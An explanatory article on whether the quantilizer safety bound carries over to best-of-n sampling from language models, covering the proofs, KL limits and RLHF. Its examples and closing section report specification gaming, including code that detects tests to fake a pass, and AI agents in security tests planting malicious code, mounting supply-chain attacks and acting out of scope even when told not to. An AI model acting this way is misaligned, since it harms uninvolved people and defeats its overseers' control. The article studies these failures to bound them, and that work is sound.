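# Does the quantilizer safety guarantee hold when choosing among language model samples?

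## The quantilizer bound and what it assumes

A quantilizer is a rule that ranks the actions a trusted chooser might ordinarily take by some score, keeps the best-scoring fraction, and picks one of those at random. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it in 2015 as a safer design for AI systems whose goals people have written down imperfectly. Her paper, *Quantilizers* (2016), is in the proceedings of AAAI's *AI, Ethics, and Society* workshop. The rule guarantees that a quantilizer keeping the top fraction q does, on average, at most 1/q times as much harm as picking ordinary actions without ranking them, however badly the score misjudges some of them.

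For years the quantilizer was mostly theory. *Quantilization*, a reference entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes it as more a theoretical tool than a practical design. Language models make it look feasible to build. They generate text by sampling one token (a word or piece of a word) after another, so they can supply many ordinary outputs for any request. Developers often draw several outputs for the same prompt, score them and keep the best. This procedure, called best-of-n, closely resembles quantilization. Whether best-of-n inherits the guarantee depends on what Taylor proved and under which assumptions.

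### Maximizing an imperfect score

Taylor contrasted the quantilizer with the expected utility maximizer, an agent that scores every available action by how good it expects the results to be and takes the one with the highest score. MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper*, gives the example of a maximizer that must make money on the stock market and disregards whether it crashes the market, because its goal doesn't include avoiding a crash.

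Milder versions of this happen in practice. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) collects several examples. A program that learned the boat-racing game CoastRunners by trial and error raised its score by driving in a small circle to hit the same boost repeatedly, and never finished the race. Simulated creatures that evolved to walk as fast as possible grew large legs and fell over, which counted as high velocity. Others gained energy from errors in how the simulator handled collisions.

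A more accurate score helps less than one might expect, because maximizing it selects for the errors that remain. Suppose a score is right for all but one in a million actions, and overstates that one by 1,000 points. Averaged over ordinary behaviour, the error is a thousandth of a point, and no reasonable amount of checking would find it. A maximizer considers all million actions and picks the overrated one, unless some correctly scored action is 1,000 points better. Taylor proposed limiting how far the search can move from ordinary behaviour, so that an error that is rare there cannot become common.

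### The definition

The ordinary behaviour is the *base distribution*, written β. Taylor suggested using a set of actions weighted by how likely a human is to perform them. For a language model, β gives the probability of each possible output for a given prompt, before any selection. The *scorer* is whatever ranks the candidates, such as a test suite for programs or a human judge for essays. *Harm*, written c, is a number, zero or greater, that the scorer does not measure. If outputs are simply harmful or not, c is 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise, and its average is the *harm rate* p, the probability that one unselected sample is harmful.

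A *q-quantilizer* ranks all possible outputs by score, keeps the highest-scoring ones until their total probability under β reaches q, and samples from those in proportion to β. An output that straddles the cutoff gets only the probability still needed to reach q. With q = 1, the quantilizer imitates β. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer restricted to outputs β could have produced. The table shows a 0.1-quantilizer on a made-up base distribution with four outputs.

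| Output | Score | Probability under β | Probability under the 0.1-quantilizer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 10 |
| B | 7 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 3.3 |
| C | 4 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

Output A fills half of the top tenth and B fills the other half, though most of B's probability falls below the cutoff. So the quantilizer picks A and B equally often.

### The bound

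Write Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer picks output a. The proof takes two lines:

Q(a) ≤ β(a)/q for every output a.

Expected harm under Q = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ β(a)c(a) = (expected harm under β)/q.

The first line follows from the definition, since outputs above the cutoff get exactly β(a)/q, the output at the cutoff gets that or less, and the rest get nothing. The second line follows from multiplying both sides of the first by c(a) and summing over all outputs. The *maximum ratio* of a selection rule is the largest factor by which it raises the probability of any output, and for a q-quantilizer it is at most 1/q. The expected cost of relying on a 0.1-quantilizer is therefore at most 10 times that of relying on the base, as MIRI puts Taylor's result, and for a 0.01-quantilizer it is at most 100 times.

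The proof doesn't depend on the quality of the scorer, so the bound holds even if an adversary designs the scorer to rank harmful outputs highest. It also holds for every harm function at once, so it covers harms that nobody thought to specify in advance.

The bound is an upper limit, and the actual harm is often well below it. If A is the only harmful output in the table, the probability of harm rises from 5% under β to 50%, the full factor of ten that the bound allows. If only B is harmful, it rises from 15% to 50%. If only D is harmful, the quantilizer removes the harm completely.

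Suppose a language model writes a program of 1,000 tokens, and 1 sample in 100,000 is harmful because it looks like ordinary code but has a security hole. The scorer is a test suite that does not check for such holes. A 0.01-quantilizer then produces a harmful program at most 1 time in 1,000. Given a million samples, ten of them harmful, it keeps the 10,000 with the best scores and picks one at random. At worst, all ten harmful programs are among those 10,000, so the chance of picking one is 1 in 1,000. If the hole is unrelated to the test results, about one harmful program in a hundred is kept and the rate stays at 1 in 100,000. If code with holes also tends to fail the tests, the rate drops.

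Scoring samples with tests creates ties, which can make the true factor smaller than 1/q. Suppose q is 0.01 and 40% of the samples pass every test. Taylor's definition spreads the choice over all the tied outputs in proportion to β, so each becomes 2.5 times likelier instead of 100 times. Carey's version orders tied outputs arbitrarily, which is simpler to write down but loses this improvement.

### Why no other rule does better

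Taylor also proved that the q-quantilizer is optimal when only the average harm under β is known. No other rule that keeps expected harm within 1/q times that average, whatever the harm turns out to be, has a higher expected score.

The proof runs the bound backwards. Imagine a rule that makes some output more than 1/q times likelier than it is under β. Put all the harm on that one output and none anywhere else. Expected harm has now gone up by more than 1/q, so the rule does not meet the condition after all. Every rule that does meet it must therefore respect a cap of β(a)/q on each output. Under such caps, the way to get the highest expected score is to fill the best output to its cap, then the next best, and so on until the probability runs out. That is the q-quantilizer. (In the table, the caps on A and B are 0.5 and 1.5, so A gets its full 0.5 and B takes what remains.)

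The quantilizer keeps the maximum ratio low by choosing at random. Other ways of combining a score with ordinary behaviour can do very badly by this standard. For example, a rule could add a bonus for familiar actions to the score and take the action with the highest total, but it would then choose the same action every time. Carey points out that where actions form a continuum, each single action has zero probability under the base, so the possible loss has no limit. Programs are discrete, so the ratio is finite, but it can still be enormous. If each of a program's 1,000 tokens had a probability of one half, the whole program would have a probability of about 1 in 10^301, and a rule that always output it would have a maximum ratio of about 10^301.

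Carey restates the theorem in terms of total value, which makes it easier to see what the choice of q involves. The true value of an action is its score plus a hidden part that the score leaves out. If the hidden part is never positive and averages no worse than −k under the base, then the true value of a q-quantilizer is on average at least

(expected score under the quantilizer) − k/q.

Suppose k is 0.01, and the average score is 10 for all samples, 12 for the top half, 14 for the top tenth and 16 for the top thousandth. The guaranteed values are then 9.99, 11.98, 13.9 and 6. Stronger selection raises the guaranteed value until the possible hidden loss grows faster than the score. If all outputs had the same score, selection would not raise the average, and plain imitation would be best.

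### The assumptions

The second line of the proof multiplies an inequality by c(a), which is valid only if c(a) is never negative. In terms of total value, the scorer may overlook bad things but must not overlook good ones. If it can overlook both without limit, the guarantee fails. Suppose two outputs, X and Y, are equally likely under β, and X has a hidden value of minus one million while Y has a hidden value of plus one million. The average is zero, so the base looks harmless. But a rule that picks X 51% of the time loses 20,000 on average, and a rule that always picks X loses one million. These losses grow in proportion to the hidden values. Carey proves the general version: when hidden value is unbounded in both directions, every rule that differs from the base can lose without limit, so only plain imitation keeps a guarantee. MIRI lists a related weakness among the results in Taylor's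 paper, which is that quantilizers behave poorly if ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

A weaker guarantee holds if hidden value never exceeds some b. Carey's bound then subtracts a further b(1 − q)/q. For example, if hidden value averages zero under the base distribution and b is 1, the bound allows a loss of 99 for a 0.01-quantilizer. That loss occurs when 99% of the outputs have a hidden value of +1 and the 1% with the best scores have −99.

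Carey's other case has a floor and no ceiling: the hidden loss on any action is at most some amount L, while the hidden gain may be anything. Here a quantilizer with q strictly between 0 and 1 is never the best choice for someone who cares only about the worst case. One option is to take the top-scoring action, with a guaranteed value of the highest score minus L. Imitation guarantees the average score minus k. Any other rule behaves like a mixture of the two, and there is always some hidden value that pushes its result down to a weighted average of the two guarantees or lower, so it cannot beat the better of them. (Carey's printed theorem has it that no rule can beat either one, which is more than the proof gives, since a weighted average can easily exceed the smaller of two numbers.)

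The probability of a security hole is never negative, so the factor-of-100 bound applies to it whatever else is true of the programs. But Carey's results show that this bound doesn't support a claim about a program's overall worth. A quantilizer may drop programs that are better in ways the tests do not measure, such as clearer ones or ones that guard against bad input nobody mentioned. Someone who wants only to limit one kind of harm can ignore this loss, but it matters when deciding whether selection is worth doing.

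The bound also assumes that average harm under the base distribution is small, because it multiplies that average by 1/q. If 1 program in 50 had a hole, the bound for a 0.01-quantilizer would be 2, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. Carey justifies the assumption by comparison with a good teacher, who may leave something out of the instructions but will show it in the demonstrations. For example, people who forget to say "do not crash the market" usually don't crash it themselves. The average depends on severity as well as frequency, so an action that people take once in a billion times, with a harm of a billion units, adds a full unit to it.

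A language model's base distribution β may only approximate the *trusted distribution* τ, which is the behaviour that people actually believe is safe, such as that of careful human authors. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post that builds on Taylor's paper, proposes getting a trustworthy base by training a model on human text and then prompting it to continue as a good person with a certain task. The post notes that the model may instead continue as someone who only thinks he is good. Taylor's proof does not address this problem, because it compares the quantilizer with β but does not compare β with τ.

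The bound also assumes a single decision. The factor 1/q covers one pick, and MIRI reports Taylor's warning that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games. The number of decisions depends on when the selection happens. If the scorer ranks finished programs, a program's 1,000 tokens together are one action, and the bound covers the program as a whole. If something selects among continuations while the model is still writing, each selection is a separate decision.

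Finally, someone must be able to sample from the base, and difficulty doing so caused much of the gap between theory and practice in the early experiments. In 2019, Carey tested quantilizers on three computer games, each with a reward that differed from what the designer wanted. In Mountain Car, where a car must get out of a valley as quickly as possible, the reward measured how far right the car was. In Hopper, where a simulated robot must hop forward, it measured how far the robot leaned forward. In Video Pinball, it was the in-game score, which players can run up by trapping the ball between two bumpers, while the true score subtracted a penalty for that trick. The base was recorded human play, with 901 games of Mountain Car, 3,835 of Hopper and 380 of pinball. Carey ranked the recordings by the flawed reward and trained a small neural network to imitate the top fraction. He compared this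 network with one that imitated all the recordings and with a reinforcement learner that maximized the flawed reward.

In all three games, the maximizers gamed the reward, scoring high on it but low on what the designer wanted, and the quantilizers outperformed them. The 0.01-quantilizer was also substantially better than plain imitation in Hopper, though milder selection there gained little. In Mountain Car and pinball, the quantilizers were somewhat worse than imitation. Carey claims in the abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, but the results support this only for the comparison with maximizers. The differences are hard to quantify because Carey plotted the scores, each from five training runs, without giving a table. The text gives a range of 0.125 to 0.5 for q, but the plot goes down to 0.01.

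Pinball was the only one of the three games where Taylor's theorem applied, because the trick can only subtract from the true score. Yet the best result came in Hopper, where hidden value had no bound in either direction. Carey names two errors that the theorem leaves out. The quantilizer had a fixed set of recordings rather than the base itself, and the network only approximated the top fraction of them. Dataset size probably mattered too. The top 1% of the 380 pinball games is about four games, hardly enough to learn pinball from, while the top 1% of the Hopper recordings is 38. Forward lean also correlated with good hopping in the human recordings, so Hopper's flawed reward was a decent guide within the range of what people did.

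A language model removes both of Carey's errors, at least with respect to β, because one can draw as many fresh samples as one can pay for and no second network has to imitate the selected ones. An exact quantilizer needs the cutoff score, so one would first estimate it from a large batch and then keep drawing until an output clears it. At q = 0.01, that second stage takes 100 draws on average. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* questions whether this is worthwhile, since the gain from selection grows only with the logarithm of 1/q while the number of draws grows with 1/q, and spending the same money on a bigger model might help more. It is cheaper to skip the cutoff, draw n outputs once, and keep the best.

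## Why best-of-n sampling inherits the bound

Best-of-n can output a text only if one of its n draws produced that text, so best-of-n satisfies a version of Taylor's bound with n in place of 1/q.

### The proof

Let Q(a) now be the probability that best-of-n outputs a. Any one of the n draws produces a with probability β(a), and if it does, it still has to win against the other draws. Adding up the chances of all n draws gives

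Q(a) = n × β(a) × (the chance that a draw wins, given that it produced a).

The last factor is a probability, so it is at most 1 and Q(a) ≤ n·β(a) for every output. As with the quantilizer, expected harm under best-of-n is therefore at most n times expected harm under β.

The argument does not depend on how the scorer works. *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling* (Block and Polyanskiy, 2023) proves the same inequality for any rule that picks one of n independent samples, including rules that compare the candidates with each other or choose partly at random. No such rule can make any output, or any set of outputs, more than n times likelier than it is in a single sample. So the bound holds whether the chooser is a test suite, a reward model (a neural network trained to predict which outputs people prefer), a person picking a favourite, or an adversary who wants the worst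 candidate to win.

In the earlier example, 1 program in 100,000 had a security hole that the tests did not check for. Best-of-100 then outputs a program with a hole at most 1 time in 1,000, the same limit as for a 0.01-quantilizer. An adversary who picks a program with a hole whenever possible almost reaches this limit, because 100 draws contain at least one such program 0.09995% of the time. If 1 program in 50 had a hole, the adversary would succeed with 87% of batches.

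### The exact ratio

When no two outputs have the same score, a draw wins if the other n − 1 draws all score lower. Write F(a) for the fraction of base samples that score lower than a. For scores that vary continuously, the ratio is then

Q(a)/β(a) = n·F(a)^(n−1),

a formula that Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, use to compare best-of-n with other ways of steering a model. The ratio reaches n only at the very top. Under best-of-19, an output at the 99th percentile becomes about 16 times likelier, one at the 90th percentile 2.9 times likelier, and a median output about 14,000 times rarer. Everything in roughly the top 15% gains probability and everything else loses it.

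A language model's outputs are discrete, so the formula is only approximate. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) derive the exact version in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*. The probability of output a is F(a)ⁿ − G(a)ⁿ, where F(a) is the chance that a base sample scores at most as high as a, and G(a) is the chance that it scores strictly lower. Here is the result for the four outputs in the earlier table, with n = 10.

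| Output | Probability under β | Under the 0.1-quantilizer | Under best-of-10 | Ratio for best-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.401 | 8.0 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.491 | 3.3 |
| C | 0.30 | 0 | 0.106 | 0.35 |
| D | 0.50 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

Output A's probability rises by less than a factor of ten, because some batches contain A more than once and only one draw can be selected. Best-of-10 still returns C, which the quantilizer never outputs, about one time in nine, when a batch contains neither A nor B. Best-of-n makes lower-ranked outputs gradually less likely instead of excluding them below a sharp cutoff, as a quantilizer does. If C were the harmful output, the quantilizer would remove the harm, but best-of-10 would only cut it to about a third.

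Ties help best-of-n in the same way they help a quantilizer, provided that best-of-n breaks them at random. A secondary criterion, such as picking the shortest program that passes every test, restores the full factor of n because it also ranks the programs that pass.

### Best-of-n against a quantilizer of equal strength

One common measure for comparing how hard the two rules select is the *win rate*, the probability that a rule's output scores higher than a single fresh sample from β, with a tie counting as half a win. For a q-quantilizer the win rate is 1 − q/2, since the fresh sample falls below the top fraction with probability 1 − q and otherwise has an even chance of losing. For best-of-n it is n/(n + 1), since the fresh sample and the n candidates are all equally likely to be the best of the n + 1 draws. Beirami and colleagues prove that n/(n + 1) is an upper limit, and ties can make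 the true win rate lower.

A quantilizer reaches a win rate of 0.95 at q = 0.1, with a maximum ratio of 10, while best-of-n needs n = 19, with a maximum ratio of 19. In general, the win rates match when q = 2/(n + 1), and best-of-n then has a maximum ratio 2n/(n + 1) times as large. That factor is always below 2, so choosing best-of-n for its simplicity less than doubles the bound. At an equal maximum ratio of 19, a quantilizer with q = 1/19 wins 97.4% of the time and best-of-19 wins 95%. This is consistent with Taylor's proof that no rule under the same limit has a higher expected score than the quantilizer.

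Most research on best-of-n measures distance from the base differently, by *KL divergence*. To compute it, take the logarithm of the ratio Q(a)/β(a) for each output and average these logarithms over the outputs that the selection rule produces:

KL = Σ Q(a) ln(Q(a)/β(a)).

A quantilizer raises the probability of everything it keeps by the same factor 1/q, so its KL divergence is ln(1/q), measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. Beirami and colleagues show that the formula researchers had commonly used for best-of-n, ln n − (n − 1)/n, is only an upper limit. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. Best-of-n can at most double the probability of the better one, so its KL divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. They also show that if no output has a probability above δ, the formula is too high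 by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For programs or essays δ is tiny, so the error hardly matters, but for a question with one short answer the error can be large.

Gui and colleagues find that the rule with the highest win rate for a given KL divergence weights each output by e^(cF), where F is again the output's percentile among base samples and the constant c sets the strength of selection. They also prove that best-of-n comes within one percentage point of this optimum at every n, with the largest gap at n = 2. Setting c = 20 gives a win rate of 0.95, so all three rules can be compared at that win rate.

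| Rule with a win rate of 0.95 | Maximum ratio | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1-quantilizer | 10 | 2.303 |
| Best-of-19 | 19 | 1.997 |
| Optimal rule for KL divergence | 20 | 1.996 |

Best-of-n has a lower KL divergence than the quantilizer but a higher maximum ratio. Whether this favours best-of-n depends on which of the two quantities limits harm.

### Why KL divergence does not limit rare harm

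If harmful samples are rare, a limit on the maximum ratio keeps harm rare. For example, if 1 sample in a million is harmful, a maximum ratio of 19 means a harm rate of at most 19 in a million, or 0.0019%.

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio, so it can stay small even when the ratio is enormous. If the rule makes an output a million times likelier, that output adds only about 13.8 nats times the probability that the rule produces it. Block and Polyanskiy illustrate this with a two-outcome example, in which the rare outcome has probability ε/n under the base and 2ε under the other distribution, a ratio of 2n. With ε = 0.05 and n = 1,000, the ratio is 2,000 and the KL divergence is 0.67 nats. With n = 1,000,000, the ratio is 2 million and the KL divergence is 1.36 nats, about double.

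A limit on KL divergence does give some protection against harm. Divide all outputs into harmful and harmless, and let p be the harm rate under β and P the harm rate under the selection rule. Grouping outputs like this never increases KL divergence, so

KL ≥ P ln(P/p) + (1 − P) ln((1 − P)/(1 − p)).

The parts of the right-hand side that do not involve p add up to at least −ln 2, and the part with 1 − p is never negative. What remains is KL ≥ P ln(1/p) − ln 2, or

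P ≤ (KL + ln 2)/ln(1/p).

For p = 1 in a million and a KL divergence of 2 nats, this allows a harm rate of up to 19.5%. The inequality is slightly loose, and solving the two-group formula exactly gives 17.9%. A rule can reach that rate by making all harmful outputs about 179,000 times likelier and scaling everything else down evenly. Best-of-19 has the same KL divergence but can't do this because it has only 19 draws.

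A safer base also helps much less under a KL limit than under a maximum ratio. If harm is a thousand times rarer under the base, at 1 in a billion, a maximum ratio of 19 allows a thousand times less harm than before. The KL inequality still allows a 13% probability of harm, because it depends on the base probability p only through its logarithm.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure that lies between these two, the average of the ratio over the outputs a rule produces. This average is 10 for the 0.1-quantilizer and 9.8 for best-of-19. An inequality the paper uses to control errors in reward models also applies to harm. For a yes-or-no harm, it gives P ≤ √(average ratio × p).

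| Known limit on the selection rule | Highest harm rate it allows when p is 1 in a million |
|---|---|
| Maximum ratio of 19 | 0.0019% |
| Average ratio of 10 | 0.32% |
| KL divergence of 2 nats | 19.5% |

These are worst cases, and a rule with a KL divergence of 2 nats may well do no harm. But among these three limits, only the one on the maximum ratio reduces the worst-case harm in proportion to how rare that harm is. Gui and colleagues raise a related, practical doubt about KL divergence, which is that policies with the same KL divergence might behave very differently. In their experiments, the length of responses varied widely in ways that the estimated KL divergence did not reflect.

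### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the main alternative to best-of-n, developers train the model to earn a high score from a reward model, minus a penalty of λ times its KL divergence from the original model, β. In the ideal case, this training gives each output a probability proportional to β(a)·e^(score/λ). As Huang and colleagues note, the ratio of this probability to β(a) is exponential in the score, so a large enough error in the score can make an output likely however rare it is under β.

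Suppose that every ordinary output scores 0, and that the reward model mistakenly gives a score of s to a harmful output with a base probability of 1 in a million. The ideal RLHF policy produces the harmful output 2% of the time if s is 10λ, 14% if s is 12λ and 55% if s is 14λ. At 12λ its KL divergence is about 1.5 nats, less than that of best-of-19, so a developer who monitored only KL divergence would see nothing unusual. Best-of-19 produces the harmful output 0.0019% of the time for every s above zero, because it uses only the order of the scores.

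Developers could get the same protection in training by replacing each score with its percentile among base samples. The ideal RLHF policy is then the optimal rule of Gui and colleagues with c = 1/λ, and its maximum ratio is c/(1 − e^(−c)), which is barely above c when c is large. Changing the penalty also works. Huang and colleagues replace KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, which averages the square of the ratio's distance from 1 and so penalizes large ratios much more heavily than KL does. The ratio then grows linearly with the score. In the example with s = 12λ, the ratio is 13 and the harm rate is 0.0013%, compared with 14% under the KL penalty.

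These ratios describe ideal policies, which a trained network only approximates. Best-of-n enforces its limit through the number of draws, but nothing similar limits the probability a trained network assigns to a harmful output, even if the network was trained to imitate best-of-n. Gui and colleagues train a model on the best and worst of several samples so that a single draw from it resembles the winner of best-of-n. This saves most of the computation, but the proof relies on counting draws from β, and the new model makes none, so its harm rate has to be measured separately.

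### Other ways to pick from the samples

Several variations on best-of-n keep a limit on the maximum ratio, and some have a lower one for the same win rate.

**Choosing at random among the top k of N draws.** A draw that makes the top k has a 1 in k chance of being the output, so the maximum ratio is at most N/k. This closely approximates a quantilizer with q = k/N and needs no separate estimate of the cutoff. Its win rate is 1 − (k + 1)/(2(N + 1)) when there are no ties. The best of 19 draws has a win rate of 0.95 and a maximum ratio of 19. Using more draws can lower the maximum ratio at the same win rate, to 14.5 with a random choice from the top 2 of 29 and to 10.9 with one from the top 10 of 109, which is close to the quantilizer's 10.

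Drawing samples until one meets a threshold makes every output that meets it 1/w times as likely, where w is the fraction of base samples that meet the threshold, and takes 1/w draws on average. Beirami and colleagues call this procedure *rewind-and-repeat* and find that it has a KL divergence of ln(1/w) and a win rate of 1 − w/2, the same as a quantilizer with q = w. They prefer best-of-n because it has a better trade-off between win rate and KL divergence. If the maximum ratio is used instead of KL divergence, rewind-and-repeat has the better trade-off.

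Choosing the threshold without knowing w is dangerous. Suppose a developer tells a program to keep sampling until some code passes all the tests, but one test is wrong and no honest solution can pass it. Only code that cheats will pass, for example by detecting the test and printing the expected answer. If 1 sample in a million does that, the loop runs for about a million draws and is certain to output a cheating program. Capping the loop at m draws fixes this. The procedure then picks its output from at most m independent samples, even if they all fail, so the maximum ratio is at most m. With a cap of 20, the chance of outputting a cheating program is at most 20 in a million.

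*ABoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2025) divides a fixed number of draws among a batch of prompts, giving more to those where further sampling looks most useful. In one example, a sample solves an easy task 95% of the time and a hard task 5% of the time. Giving each task 25 draws solves 1.72 tasks on average. Giving each task 10 draws first, then the remaining 30 to an unsolved task, solves 1.87. But the hard task can now receive 40 draws, so its maximum ratio can rise from 25 to 40. If harmful shortcuts are most common on hard tasks, the largest ratio applies where the harm rate is highest.

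A slightly tighter bound holds if the decision to draw again depends only on earlier draws. The maximum ratio is then at most the expected number of draws. This is because an output a must appear at least once to win, and the expected number of times it appears is β(a) times the expected number of draws. The number of draws includes discarded ones. A developer who wants 10 different answers and discards duplicates may need hundreds of draws when one answer is very common, and rare answers then become much more than 10 times likelier.

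*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proposes drawing n samples and choosing one at random, with weights proportional to e^(score/λ). As λ approaches zero this becomes ordinary best-of-n, and as λ grows it becomes plain sampling from β. The paper proves that the KL divergence between the ideal RLHF policy and this rule falls in proportion to 1/n. It also proves that ordinary best-of-n has no such guarantee in general and can remain far from that policy. For scores between 0 and 1, the divergence under the soft rule is at most sinh²(1/(2λ))/n. This bound falls below 0.1 nats after 14 draws at λ = 0.5, but only after about 55,000 at λ = 0.1.

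The maximum ratio for soft best-of-n is at most n, like that of any rule that picks from n draws. The paper's formula for the output probabilities implies that, for scores between 0 and 1, the ratio is also at most e^(1/λ). At λ = 0.5 this second limit is 7.4, so the guarantee still holds with a ratio of at most 7.4 even if a developer draws a thousand samples. At λ = 0.1 it is about 22,000, so in practice n is the lower limit.

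### Candidates must be fresh draws

The proof assumes that each candidate, taken by itself, has the distribution β. Independent samples from the same model with the same prompt satisfy this, but revisions do not, because a model revising a program has a different prompt, which includes the earlier program and the tests it failed. A program that recognizes test 7 and prints the right answer may be very rare among first attempts but fairly common among attempts by a model that has just read that test 7 failed. Selecting from ten successive revisions can therefore make such a program far more than ten times as likely as it is under β.

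The same problem arises when a model lists ten alternatives in one response, since each alternative depends on the ones before it. It also arises when a search procedure repeatedly takes the highest-scoring candidates and prompts the model for variations on them.

A weaker bound still holds in all these cases. The chance that the final output is harmful is at most the sum of the candidates' harm rates, each measured under the conditions that produced that candidate. For ten fresh draws, that sum is 10p. For a first draft and nine revisions, it is p plus nine harm rates that nobody can infer from p. A developer can also treat the whole process of drafting and revising as a single draw, run it n times from the beginning, and pick the best final version. The chance of harm is then at most n times the harm rate of the whole process.

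### Candidates that run before scoring

We have assumed so far that only the winning output can cause harm. That is true if a developer reads candidate programs or tests them in isolation and deletes the losers, but not if scoring a candidate means letting it act in the world. For example, scoring might involve sending an email to see whether the customer replies, or running a repair on a live database to see whether the errors stop.

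If all n candidates are executed before one is chosen, the choice can't undo the harm they have already done. If the harms simply add up, the expected total is exactly n times the expected harm of a single sample from β. Suppose 1 repair script in 1,000 deletes customer records. Trying ten scripts on the live database causes 1 deletion per 100 repair jobs on average, even with a perfect scorer that never selects a destructive script. If the scripts ran on a copy, the same scorer would prevent nearly all the deletions. The factor n, which was a worst case for text, is therefore the actual increase in expected harm when candidates run on the live system. The increase may be even larger, since each script after the first runs on a database that earlier scripts have already changed, and its harm rate there may differ from the one measured on a clean copy.

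This also reverses the advantage of some variants. Choosing at random from the top 10 of 109 draws has a maximum ratio of 10.9, compared with 19 for best-of-19. But if the candidates act before scoring, choosing from the top 10 causes 109 times the base's expected harm, compared with 19 times for best-of-19.

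## How often unselected samples are harmful

Every bound so far limits harm to some multiple of p, the harm rate of one unselected sample. The earlier examples used made-up values of p, but measurements on real models range from less than 1 in 1,000 to more than one half. Much of that spread comes from what the testers counted as harm and which prompts they used, so a measured rate helps only if the test resembled the situation in which the selection will happen.

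### What p has to measure

Some samples, such as an insult or a leaked home address, do harm as text, while others do harm only when something acts on them. A command that deletes a directory is harmless in a tutorial but destructive when a program with access to a company's files runs it. For an agent, a language model that issues commands and reads the results in a loop, the sample is the whole run, so its harm depends on the machines and people the agent interacts with as well as on the model.

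A low rate of harmful text does not imply a low rate of harmful action. In July 2026, during a security test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a stranger's software project. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the model from a summary of its work just before the attack and simulated everything that followed. They edited the summary to add evidence that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With about four such edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. It still attacked in every run, even with 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. A tester who judged the model only by its answers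 would have greatly underestimated p, the chance that a single sample is harmful. With p at 3 in 25, the bound of n times p exceeds 100% once n reaches 9.

The harm rate p depends on the prompt as well as the kind of harm. The proof for best-of-n applies to one prompt at a time, so p is the harm rate for that prompt, but testers usually report an average over many prompts. Suppose a model is never harmful on 999 prompts and harmful half the time on one more. The average p is 1 in 2,000, and best-of-10 does harm at most 1 time in 200 on average, because the inequality stays true when both sides are averaged over the prompts. But for the one harmful prompt, the limit is 10 × 0.5 = 5, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 1. The averaged limit also requires the same n for every prompt and the same mix of prompts in use as in testing.

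*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman and colleagues, 2020), an early and widely used test of harmful text, reported a different quantity again. The researchers had models continue each snippet of web text 25 times and recorded how toxic the worst continuation was. This is best-of-25 with a scorer that picks the most toxic text, so it measures the outcome that the bound is supposed to limit. If 2% of a prompt's continuations are toxic, the worst of 25 is toxic about 40% of the time, and the bound is 25 × 2%, or 50%. It is harder to recover p from the worst-of-25 figure. If the worst continuation is toxic for 40% of prompts, p may be 2% for every prompt, or it may be near 1 for 40% of prompts and zero for the rest. The average p is 2% in the first case and 40% in the second.

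### Rates measured on agents

Four tests of one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, show how much p can vary. In the mildest, OpenAI simulated ordinary internal coding tasks and counted flags for seriously misaligned behaviour, according to its system card (the developer's own safety report) for the next model, GPT-6 Astra. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the card's counts as 73 flags in 54,218 tasks for Sol and 34 for Astra.

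The other three come from UK AISI's security tests. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI tested tried to cheat at least sometimes. By AISI's definition, a model cheats when it pursues its goal through an action that is outside the permitted scope or expressly forbidden. Sol did so in 12.6% of tests. The July incident happened during 122 runs by seven models on simulated networks connected to the live internet. AISI disclosed that 10 runs went out of scope, 9 of Mythos 5's 43 and 1 of Sol's 35. AISI then built a fully simulated test of the most serious behaviour, in which Sol's rate was 6.3%.

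| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol | What counted as harm | Rate | Smallest n at which n × p reaches 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated coding tasks | A flag for higher-severity misalignment | 0.13% | 743 |
| Security runs with live internet | Any out-of-scope action | 2.9% | 35 |
| Simulated security scenarios | Attempted delivery of malicious code | 6.3% | 16 |
| Security evaluations | Any out-of-scope or prohibited action | 12.6% | 8 |

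The live-internet figure is based on a single event, and the four definitions of harm differ. Even so, applying the first rate to difficult security work could produce an error of nearly a hundredfold.

*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes the simulated test. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that the real target depends on. An automated pipeline wrote 100 scenarios, with guidance on which situations tend to bring out such behaviour. Each scenario gave the model a hard security challenge on a few permitted subnetworks, with internet access that seemed to have been left on by accident. Most runs began with a summary of earlier attempts, all of which had failed. A second model, usually Anthropic's Opus 5, invented the result of every command, so nothing reached a real system. The researchers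 ran each scenario five times, with a limit of 200 turns, and switched off the classifiers that OpenAI normally uses to block this kind of activity.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Astra carried out a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. The older GPT-5.5 did so in none of its runs, but Souly and colleagues ran it on fewer scenarios. The rates could have been higher with longer runs, since models sometimes used up their turns trying to create a fake account.

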